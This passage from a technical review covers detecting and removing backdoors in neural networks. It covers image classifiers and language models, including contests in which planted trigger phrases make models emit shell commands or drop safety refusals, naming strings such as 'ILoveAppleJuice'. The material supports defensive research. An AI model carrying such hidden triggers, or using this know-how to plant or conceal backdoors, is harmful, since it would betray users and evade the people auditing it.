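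Swapping the features in M between the two images also swaps their labels. In practice, Ex-Ray fits one mask to many pairs of images.

It does this twice. The mask M₁ separates clean images of V from clean images of T. The mask M₂ separates clean images of V from the same images with the recovered trigger added. Ex-Ray calls the trigger natural if the two masks overlap enough:

$$\textstyle\sum\min(M_1,M_2)\;>\;\beta\,\min\big(\sum M_1,\;\sum M_2\big)$$

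For example, if M₁ selects features 3, 5 and 8 and M₂ selects 3, 5 and 9, they share two features out of three, and the threshold β determines whether that is enough to classify the trigger as natural. With few clean images, the masks can differ by accident. Ex-Ray therefore also classifies a trigger as natural if each mask, used in place of the other, exchanges the labels on more than 80% of images.

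The condition has to hold in both directions because a patch can turn a V into a T by hiding what makes it a V, without adding anything typical of T. In one clean model, masks computed in a single direction shared only one feature even though the trigger was natural, while masks computed in both directions shared many. Measuring how far triggered images are from real images of the target class doesn't work either. In one comparison, the distance was smaller for a planted trigger (0.59) than for a natural one (0.74), the reverse of what a defender would hope for.

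### How much Ex-Ray improved existing scanners

Liu and colleagues ran ABS with generous size limits so that it would miss few backdoors, then used Ex-Ray to discard the triggers it classified as natural. Each cell in the table gives the result for ABS alone, then for ABS with Ex-Ray. The last column gives the accuracy of calling every model clean, calculated from the numbers of models.

| Models and triggers | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Accuracy | All called clean |
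|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254, then 198 of 276 | 218, then 19 of 552 | 71%, then 88% | 67% |
| Round 2, filters | 260, then 204 of 276 | 293, then 32 of 552 | 63%, then 87% | 67% |
| Round 3, polygons | 235, then 200 of 252 | 208, then 46 of 504 | 70%, then 87% | 67% |
| Round 3, filters | 213, then 149 of 252 | 334, then 39 of 504 | 53%, then 81% | 67% |
| Round 4, polygons | 137, then 105 of 143 | 355, then 53 of 504 | 44%, then 86% | 78% |
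| Round 4, filters | 331, then 242 of 361 | 376, then 46 of 504 | 53%, then 81% | 58% |
| ImageNet, patches | 7, then 7 of 7 | 7, then 0 of 17 | 71%, then 100% | 71% |

With these limits, ABS alone did better than calling every model clean in only two of the seven rows, and only by a few points. Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms. It also discarded up to 30% of the correct detections, which is a serious drawback if a missed backdoor is much worse than a false alarm. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of a third scanner by 2% to 15%.

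Ex-Ray can help only if the planted trigger is unlike the target class. An attacker who used a junco's beak as the trigger for "junco" would probably get past it. CSO-LLM missed the trigger "fabulous magnificent" because that trigger also resembled its target class.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

Most of the models in the table come from TrojAI's public training sets, where researchers can see which models have backdoors and adjust their settings accordingly. The programme's official scores come from other models that the research teams never saw. As Reese and colleagues describe, each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, and staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran it on the hidden models without network access, so teams could not inspect those models by hand. Across the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with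 backdoors, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. On the hidden models from rounds 2 to 4, ABS alone had a ROC-AUC between 0.55 and 0.82, and adding Ex-Ray raised it to about 0.90.

Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion by three teams over 17 rounds. The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.61 to 1.00, and much of that variation was between teams. The Purdue team, which developed K-Arm, DBS and BAIT, never scored below 0.90. In the image round of February 2021, the three teams scored 0.90, 0.93 and 0.61 on the same kind of models.

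The ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models, which is of limited use to someone with a single model to judge. TrojAI also recorded the cross-entropy, which averages −log p over the models, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct verdict. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% gets 0.69. In August 2020 one team's detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than that of a constant 50%, because it gave high probabilities to wrong verdicts.

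Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion assumes "the trigger is consistent and small (in the feature space)". They judged its performance acceptable in more than half of the TrojAI rounds, presumably rounds in which the assumption was roughly true.

### What TrojAI found about natural triggers

The summary of TrojAI's final report warns that models can learn "natural trojans" from their training data, such as an association between cows and grass, and that attackers might exploit these like planted triggers. The experiments later in the report suggest the problem is less serious.

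The testers looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 1% to 14% of the clean models in each of 12 rounds. In the worst round, which used text classifiers, 36 of the 252 clean models met this criterion, and half of the 36 had been trained on a collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used in the round. The reviews may encourage natural triggers, or they may just differ from the training data of the models the teams used to tune their detectors. The misjudged models also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, even though TrojAI had introduced it in the third round to suppress natural triggers and Liu and colleagues credit it with reducing false alarms. Reese and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, and the pattern did not appear in every round.

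In another experiment, the testers searched for patches in the traffic-sign models of round 11, whose planted triggers were polygons on the sign or filters over the image. Large patches worked on nearly every model, clean or backdoored, because the classifier treated the patch as the sign. Patches the size of a planted polygon, covering 5% to 15% of the sign, were weaker. A few in the backdoored models succeeded more than 80% of the time, and most of these were the planted trigger. When the class under attack had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to the attacker's own target. Without the patches that matched planted triggers, results were similar for clean and backdoored models, and no small patch succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

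Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are a weaker phenomenon and did not distort the programme's scores. But they drew that conclusion from round 11, where it was easy to reach because only 1 of the 108 clean models had fooled most detectors. ODSCAN reports that the success rates of natural and recovered triggers overlap in object detectors.

There is much less evidence about natural triggers in language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of them, and in their own experiments they examined how poisoned models distribute attention, not how often clean models have natural triggers.

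### Two contests to recover planted strings

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, entrants received a language model with 1,000 planted triggers. Each trigger was an ordinary-looking phrase that made the model write one of 100 malicious target texts, such as a shell command, and each target had ten triggers. Entrants knew all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other 800 triggers. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), entrants also had the model's weights from before the backdoors were planted.

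The organisers scored separately how reliably the submitted strings produced the targets and how closely they matched the planted triggers. The second score, called recall, was based on the runs of words that the strings and triggers had in common. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) lists the winning team's results as 0.987 for producing the targets and 0.167 for recall, where 1 is perfect on both. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, and nobody identified the planted triggers.

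Straznickas and colleagues, who won one of the contest's tracks, found strings for every target, in 17 seconds each on average. They also explain why the search missed the planted triggers. When they started it from a planted trigger, it stayed there in only about 33% of cases. In the rest, it moved to a nearby string that produced the target with higher probability. A search for the most effective string will therefore usually miss the attacker's trigger, even when it starts there. The 33% figure is for a model that the organisers had trained to resist such searches. In an earlier practice model, the search stayed at only 5.5% of the planted triggers.

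*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits the same results and questions whether existing trigger-recovery methods are suitable for auditing models. That doubt is fair if the auditor needs the attacker's phrase. Straznickas and colleagues point out that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the phrase, and the contest did not test detection.

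Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest with a different kind of backdoor. They trained five chatbots from the same 7-billion-parameter base model to refuse harmful requests, except when the request ended with a secret string. Entrants knew that the string came at the end and could submit 5 to 15 tokens. They had all five chatbots to compare and a reward model, a separate network that scores how safe a reply is. A month before the deadline, the organisers also told them that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

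Twelve teams submitted 58 strings. One, "ILoveAppleJuice", matched a planted string exactly, and another from the same team lacked only the exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Without any string, the chatbots' average safety scores were between about 2 and 3, and the planted strings lowered them to between −5 and −12. Of the 57 strings that were not exact matches, 28 also brought the score below −3. One team submitted "handsome_chenjinhao" for all five models, and it scored −3.8 on the first and above zero on the others. Rando and colleagues mention one string that lowered the score further than the planted trigger on the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, though it shared no tokens with that trigger. Their results table contains a second for the same model.

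The two best entries relied on comparing the five chatbots. Training on poisoned examples changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, so those embeddings differ most from one model to another. For four of the models, this comparison narrowed the candidates from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62. The entrant who came closest on the global-warming string saw "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stand out, and guessed the rest from the hint about readable English. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several matching models with different backdoors. They had also poisoned 25% of the training data, five times what such an attack needs.

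Every model in both contests had a backdoor, and the entrants knew it, so neither contest measured false alarms. A working string would also have been weak evidence that a model had been tampered with, because the search Straznickas and colleagues used to find their strings is a standard method for making untampered chatbots misbehave. They used it for that in the other half of the contest.

### Checks before calling a model backdoored

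The most informative check is to run the same search with the same settings on models known to be clean. If it finds equally small or effective triggers in them, the trigger recovered from the suspect model is little evidence that one was planted. The clean models should match the suspect in architecture, task, training data and amount of adversarial training, because TrojAI's misjudged models differed from the rest in some of these respects.

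The number of clean models limits what the defender can claim. If a scanner raises no false alarms on n clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}$$

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Scanner results should be reported with the false-alarm rate and the number of clean models tested. Many published results tested too few clean models to support a low rate.

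The recovered trigger also has to work on inputs that the search did not use. TrojAI's fourth round supplied only 2 to 5 clean images, compared with 10 to 20 in earlier rounds, and ABS raised more false alarms in that round than in any other. If the search uses only three images, a patch that works on 60% of images has a 22% chance of working on all three, and a search that tries thousands of patches will find one that does. Testing that patch on 50 fresh images would show that it fails on many of them.

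Neural Cleanse compares recovered triggers across labels, which helps to distinguish planted triggers from those that work because two classes are similar. A defender can also search in the opposite direction. If one small patch turns hummingbirds into juncos and another turns juncos into hummingbirds, the two classes are probably just alike. For a language model, the equivalent check is to search for triggers that produce unrelated target texts of the same length. If those texts are as easy to produce as the suspected one, the search shows only that the model is easy to steer.

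### Why most alarms can be false

TrojAI's test sets were about half backdoored, but a collection of downloaded models probably contains far fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company scans 10,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors. Its scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so an alarm is right only 15% of the time. In general, if a share π of models have backdoors, d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

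$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

With π at one half, as in TrojAI, the same scanner's alarms would be right 95% of the time.

Suppose the company adds a second check, which dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also 20% of the correct ones, roughly as Ex-Ray did. That leaves 72 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 59% of the remaining alarms are correct, but the company now misses 28 backdoored models instead of 10.

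## Removing the backdoor by retraining on a recovered trigger

Once a search has found a patch that produces the target, the defender can train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues tested this on the six backdoored models from their detection experiments. They took 10% of the original training images (or all of them for PubFig, which has only 5,850), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these, kept the correct label on every image, and trained the model for one pass over the resulting set. They then measured accuracy on clean test images and the attack success rate of the attacker's own trigger, which they had because these were test models.

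For comparison, the retraining was repeated with the original trigger in place of the recovered one, and again with no trigger. The table gives the original trigger's attack success rate.

| Model | Before | Retrained on recovered trigger | Retrained on original trigger | Retrained on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
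| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Retraining on clean data alone barely weakened the backdoor in the four white-square models. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it. Retraining with the recovered trigger worked nearly as well as retraining with the original on digits and traffic signs, but left an attack success rate of 6% to 7% in the two face recognisers. In PubFig, this may be because the recovered trigger was less than a third of the original's size. The two were nearly the same size in YouTube Face, so size can't explain the result there.

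In the Trojan Attack models, by contrast, retraining on clean data removed most or all of the backdoor. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's retuning of particular neurons, which means that clean images can disable the backdoor by resetting a few of them. Training on poisoned data instead adjusts every layer. The Trojan Attack had also lowered the models' accuracy from 77.2% to about 71%, and all three kinds of retraining raised it to about 79%.

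The recovered patches for these two models looked least like the attacker's triggers. The results are weak evidence that unlearning tolerates a poor match, because retraining without any trigger also nearly removed the backdoors.

### When the recovered trigger stops working but the original doesn't

Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, which switches off neurons instead of retraining them. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more strongly each responded to images with the recovered trigger than to clean ones. They then set the neurons' outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model stopped responding to the trigger.

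In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor on their own, but pruning only those did not stop it, because lower-ranked neurons could also activate it.

In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. The relevant neurons had an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered trigger and 17.1 with the original. Because the original trigger activated these neurons more strongly, it could still work through the neurons that remained after pruning had disabled the recovered trigger.

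A defender has only the recovered trigger to test, so they would not have seen the 87.3% and the repair would have looked largely successful. They can run the search again on the repaired model. If it finds another small, effective patch, the repair has failed, but finding none is less informative because these searches sometimes miss real triggers.

### Pushing the trigger towards another wrong answer

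A repair can also fail while the attack success rate of the original trigger falls to zero. This can happen with gradient ascent, a form of unlearning that trains the model to do badly on poisoned examples instead of training it to answer them correctly. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain the problem for text classifiers. The loss on a triggered input is −log p\_t, where p\_t is the probability of the target label. Its slopes with respect to the scores z that the model gives each label are

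$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\neq t)$$

Raising the loss therefore lowers the target's score and raises every other label's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a triggered news article gets probabilities of 0.90 for the target "business", 0.08 for "sport" and 0.02 for "world". The slopes of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.10, 0.08 and 0.02, so "sport" gains most, even if the article is about an election. The trigger may then produce "sport" instead of "business", which the usual attack success rate would not show because it counts only "business".

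Retraining with correct labels, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Chapagain and colleagues instead propose training the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. Their objective penalises differences between the two outputs and between the corresponding internal representations, along with errors on clean text and large changes to the weights. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs is at most ε, the trigger can't shift any label's probability by more than √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points when ε = 0.02. The bound holds only for input–trigger pairs whose divergence is that small, and Chapagain and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the backdoor. The method also requires a known or reconstructed trigger.

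Accuracy on triggered inputs is a better test of any method than the attack success rate alone, because it also counts as errors the inputs that the trigger causes the model to misclassify as something other than the attacker's target label.

### Language models with a known trigger

Zhang and colleagues repaired text classifiers using triggers that a language model had proposed. Kim and colleagues studied chatbots in the easier case where the trigger is known exactly. They planted backdoors in two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. The three target outputs were an insult, a refusal to help, and a line of code containing a secret key. Each had two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a "Current year" phrase.

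One of the defences they tested is the text equivalent of unlearning in images. It puts the trigger into 100 ordinary prompts, keeps the ordinary replies, and fine-tunes the model on these pairs. Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without retraining. It runs prompts with and without the trigger, averages each layer's activations for each set, and takes the difference between the two averages. It then removes the part of this difference that lies along the average without the trigger, and treats the rest as the backdoor's direction, b. Finally, it changes the weights so that the layer can no longer write anything in that direction (weight orthogonalisation).

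The simplest such edit has a side effect, because b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one Gemma model, removing b alone raised the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore finds four directions associated with refusal, collects them as the columns of a matrix R, and changes a layer's output weights W to

$$W' = W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b$$

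The vector u is the component of b orthogonal to the refusal directions. The formula removes the backdoor direction by making bᵀW′ zero, and leaves the refusal directions unchanged by keeping RᵀW′ equal to RᵀW. NEEDLE applies this edit from layer 12 upwards, correcting each layer for drift caused by the earlier edits. In the same Gemma model, harmful replies then rose by 6 points instead of 14.

On average, NEEDLE cut the attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. Fine-tuning with the trigger left it at 29% on Gemma and 30% on Qwen. The results differed sharply between targets. The table gives the range over both models and both triggers.

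| Target | Attack success after fine-tuning with the trigger | Attack success after NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0% to 1% | 0.5% to 3% |
| Refusal | 0.5% | 0% to 15.5% |
| Secret key in code | 84% to 91.5% | 0% |

Fine-tuning removed the first two kinds of backdoor almost completely but hardly affected the third, the code backdoor. This is probably because the code backdoor responds to its trigger only in coding requests, and the 100 prompts used for fine-tuning came from a general collection of instructions. NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction of that backdoor, so it had information that the fine-tuning lacked. The comparison suggests that knowing the exact trigger isn't always enough, and that the defender also needs to know which kinds of request it works on. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests might still remove the code backdoor.

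NEEDLE did worst on the refusal backdoor, where the behaviour to remove closely resembles the behaviour to protect. Fine-tuning did remove this backdoor, but it raised the rate of harmful replies by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that NEEDLE depends on how accurately the trigger was identified. They did not test it with the kind of rough reconstruction that scanners return. The pruning result is a reason for caution here, because NEEDLE, like pruning, relies on the trigger activating the right parts of the model.

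### Removing one backdoor to suppress others

A defender who has found one trigger can't be sure it is the only one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested what happens to the other backdoors in a language model when a defender removes one. They studied eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made a model continue in French. The other backdoors switched the text to German, made its tone positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

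To remove a backdoor, the researchers briefly trained the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the backdoor's trigger, followed by the normal continuation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors active, so further training alone doesn't explain their removal.

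The two backdoors with a fixed sentence, however, kept attack success rates close to 100% on average after other kinds of backdoor were removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching language, but they did not test this.

They did measure why some removals carry over. For a backdoor b, they took texts containing its trigger and recorded how far its own removal shifted the activations of each component of the model. This gives a list of shifts, d\_b. They made the same list for the removal of another backdoor, b′, still using texts with b's trigger, and added up the absolute differences between the two lists:

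$$\text{distance}(b',b)=\lVert d_{b'}-d_b\rVert_1$$

The attack success rate of b stayed high until this distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success (where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly) was 0.88 to 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for the Gaperon models.

If this holds more widely, a defender could suppress an attacker's backdoor by planting a few backdoors in the suspect model and then removing them. Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor works similarly, but the defender has to know the attacker's target. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, removal carried over between different targets, such as lower-case text and French, which would make knowing the target less important.

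Bouger and colleagues propose adding a new backdoor and then removing it to weaken an older, unknown one, but they don't test this defence. They planted all eight backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models together, so the one they removed was never newer than the others. The closest evidence comes from Gaperon, whose developers planted the French and German backdoors during the original training. Bouger and colleagues added the other six later, and removing the lower-case one weakened both older backdoors.

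There are also several reasons a defender couldn't rely on it yet. All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. They note that this pair of backdoors was not the best choice for the test. Fixed sentences mostly survived, and an attacker could look for other backdoors whose removal requires unusual changes. The defender also can't check whether an unknown backdoor is gone, because measuring either the distance or the attack success rate requires its trigger.

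### Complete removal and its cost

The TrojAI programme reached a similar conclusion about removal in general. Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damage to normal performance an unsolved problem, and write that current methods can't guarantee that a backdoor is fully gone. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

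ASR is the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues' repair of the traffic-sign model would score 0.96, because it removed nearly all of the attack and kept 96% of the accuracy. On TrojAI's own traffic-sign classifiers, one team's method scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). The method corrects activations as the model runs, and the team had trained it on other models with known backdoors. For language models, where a general knowledge test replaces accuracy, the highest score on the leaderboard shown in the report was 0.52. A method that halved the attack success rate without damaging the model would score 0.50.

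The second factor in fidelity includes both the effect of removing the backdoor and any effect the retraining would have on a model without one. The traffic-sign model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points after Wang and colleagues' unlearning. It fell by 4.5 points after the same training on clean images alone, which left the backdoor in place, so the extra training could account for the whole loss after unlearning.

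Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE* (not the BTI-DBF group), propose measuring this by running the same defence on a never-poisoned twin, a model trained with the same recipe and random seed but without the backdoor. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that is subtracted when weighing its contents. Their software required some poisoned images in the training set, so most of their twins were trained with ten among 50,000, and they used only twins in which the attack failed.

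They ran Neural Cleanse's detection and repair on 11 photograph classifiers with a patch trigger, and it cleared the backdoor in eight. In those eight runs, the backdoored models lost 1.53 points of accuracy on average and their backdoor-free twins lost 1.31. Most of the loss that a paper would normally attribute to removing a backdoor therefore also occurred in models without one. The twins' average loss would have been higher if Neural Cleanse had repaired all of them. It wrongly flagged and repaired only 5 of the 11 twins, and those lost 2.71 points on average, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that repairing wrongly flagged labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

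The difference between 1.53 and 1.31 still can't be taken as the loss caused by removing the backdoor. The backdoored models started 2.06 points below their twins and ended 2.28 points below them after the repair. The extra loss could be either 0.22 or 2.28 points, depending on whether the initial gap is included, and Xu and colleagues argue that the data are not enough to decide. They recommend reporting the twin's loss beside the usual figure without subtracting it.

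Comparison with the twin also shows why some repairs seem to improve a model. BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet and two other attacks never lower the learning rate, so those models finish training with lower accuracy than they could have reached. A defence that trains them further makes up some of the difference. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for WaNet, the twins' starting accuracy rose from 91.5% to 94.2%, and three common defences went from raising accuracy by an average of 1.84 points to lowering it by an average of 0.78. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two had based a claim of no accuracy loss mainly on models trained without lowering the learning rate.

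Building an exact twin requires knowing which training examples were poisoned, so a defender with a downloaded model can't do it. The defender can instead use an independently trained clean model with the same design and training recipe. For ordinary fine-tuning, the average error from this substitution is a fraction of a point. For Neural Cleanse, it was at least 1.58 points, which is larger than the loss being measured, so the defender would have to average over several clean models.

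## Adversarial training on inputs when no trigger has been recovered

Unlearning needs a trigger to train on, and the search for one may fail. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces I-BAU, a method that needs no separate search. At each step, I-BAU finds the single change to the input that causes the most errors and trains the model to answer correctly despite it. The defender supplies the suspect model and some clean data, and doesn't need to know the target label or try each label in turn.

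### One change for every image

Zeng and colleagues look for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The x_i are clean images, the y_i are their correct labels, f_θ is the model and L is the loss. In the inner problem, the defender searches for the change δ, no larger than C, that most increases the average loss when added to every image. In the outer problem, the defender adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

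Ordinary adversarial training defends against adversarial examples, so it gives each image a change of its own:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le C} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For the same C, choosing a separate δ for each image makes a harder test than using one shared δ, because every image could use the shared δ but most have a more damaging one of their own. A model that does well against separate δs therefore does at least as well against a shared one. But ordinary adversarial training, which uses separate δs, tends to reduce accuracy a lot, and most of the changes it trains against affect only one image. A trigger has to work on many images, so I-BAU searches only for changes that do.

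In theory, a shared change also needs fewer clean images. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error rate on new images exceeds the error rate on the n clean images (counting narrowly correct answers as errors) by at most

$$\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}$$

where C_θ limits the size of the weights and χ the size of the images. The matching result for separate changes multiplies the first term by the square root of the number of input values, which is about 55 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. Neither result guarantees much for a small set. With 100 clean images and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 37 percentage points.

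The inner search raises the loss on the correct label because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker wants. The search also doesn't depend on how many labels the attacker has infected. Zeng and colleagues regard Neural Cleanse's method of unlearning a recovered trigger as a special case of the same problem, in which the defender solves the inner and outer parts separately.

An untargeted search may, however, find a weakness other than the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, ran untargeted searches on backdoored photograph classifiers, altering one image at a time. The attacker's target label was among those the searches reached least often. In a model with a WaNet backdoor, only 1.03% of the altered images received the target label, although a search aimed at that label succeeded on 99% of images. Abad and colleagues explain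 that an untargeted search crosses the nearest boundary between classes, which for most images is unrelated to the backdoor. I-BAU's shared change should be more likely to use the backdoor, because few other small changes affect every image, but its objective doesn't guarantee this.

### Why plain alternation was unstable

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between finding the worst δ for the current weights and updating the weights against it. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a photograph classifier with a white-square trigger, using an existing method for computing universal perturbations. The attack success rate varied widely between runs. Within a run it mostly fell, but slowly and erratically.

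They give two main reasons. The existing method builds a shared change by adding up changes made for individual images, and these can cancel out. Alternation also treats δ as fixed while it updates the weights, which would be correct if δ were the exact maximum, but in practice the inner search stops before reaching it.

I-BAU instead estimates how δ would move as the weights change. Write H(δ, θ) for the average loss and δ(θ) for the change that the search returns. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights then has two parts:

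$$\nabla_\theta H+\Big(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H,\qquad \frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\approx-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H$$

Plain alternation uses only the first part. The second part is zero if the search has reached a true peak, because ∇_δ H is zero there, so it corrects for searches that stopped early. The sum of the two parts is the implicit hypergradient in the paper's title.

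An invented loss with one weight, θ, and a one-number input, δ, shows the effect. Let H = θδ − δ²/2, with θ = 2. The loss is highest at δ = 2, where its slope with respect to θ is 2. If the search stops halfway, at δ = 1, the first part of the gradient is only 1. The second part is the estimate of dδ/dθ, which is 1, times ∇_δ H, which is 2 − 1 = 1. Adding it brings the total to 2, the same as at the true peak. The correction is exact here because the loss is a parabola in δ. For a neural network it is approximate, and I-BAU estimates it with about five steps of an iterative solver because inverting the matrix would take too much computation.

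I-BAU suppressed the attack on the classifier from the 20 runs after one weight update. The attack success rate then fell more smoothly than with plain alternation.

### Results on eleven attacks

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. They usually poisoned 20% of the training data and used 5,000 clean images for the repair. Their main experiments used seven triggers: a white square, a blended cartoon picture, two nearly invisible patterns, a smooth pattern designed to avoid detection based on its frequencies, and the Trojan Attack's square and watermark.

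On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On traffic signs, it reduced the rate to 5% or less, and accuracy rose slightly. Neural Cleanse took an average of 385 seconds to bring the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 below 20%, while I-BAU took 7 seconds. The difference was larger on the 43 traffic-sign classes, where Neural Cleanse took 1,865 seconds and I-BAU took 8, because I-BAU doesn't go through the labels.

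I-BAU's CIFAR-10 results depend on a favourable stopping rule. Accuracy falls as the repair continues, so Zeng and colleagues reported the results at the point where I-BAU's accuracy had dropped to about that of the best competing defence. A defender repairing a single model would not have that reference point for deciding when to stop.

I-BAU also worked when the attacker had infected most of the labels. In a test where seven triggers targeted seven of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, Neural Cleanse found none of them, because it relies on infected labels being a minority. I-BAU cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 13%, but it needed more than 200 rounds, and accuracy fell from 86% to 77%.

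The six competing defences were Neural Cleanse, two later methods that also reconstruct triggers (DeepInspect and TABOR), fine-pruning, neural attention distillation (which fine-tunes the model guided by a second, "teacher" network) and training with noisy gradients. The last needs the poisoned training data, so Zeng and colleagues left it out when they varied the number of clean images. The table gives accuracy and then attack success rate for CIFAR-10 models with the Trojan watermark. Before repair, these were 85% and nearly 100%.

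| Defence | 2,500 clean images | 500 clean images | 100 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 78%, 7% | 78%, 26% | 84%, 100% |
| DeepInspect | 81%, 10% | 80%, 1% | 70%, 1% |
| TABOR | 80%, 33% | 77%, 22% | 83%, 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 81%, 100% | 78%, 86% | 73%, 98% |
| Attention distillation | 47%, 7% | 39%, 9% | 36%, 6% |
| I-BAU | 82%, 7% | 80%, 5% | 77%, 4% |

With 100 clean images, only I-BAU removed the backdoor without losing more than 10 points of accuracy, and it lost 8. The test covered one trigger, which was probably easy for I-BAU to find. Zeng and colleagues remark that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers more readily than the others because the attack optimises them to strongly activate the network.

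The other four attacks are a harder test of the formula because they don't add one fixed pattern to an image. One replaces the whole image with a cartoon cat, and the others are WaNet, an input-aware attack, and an attack that hides its trigger during poisoning. I-BAU reduced the success rate of all four to about 11% or less, close to the 10% expected by chance on CIFAR-10. WaNet's success rate fell from 99.6% to 10.8%, while the model's accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

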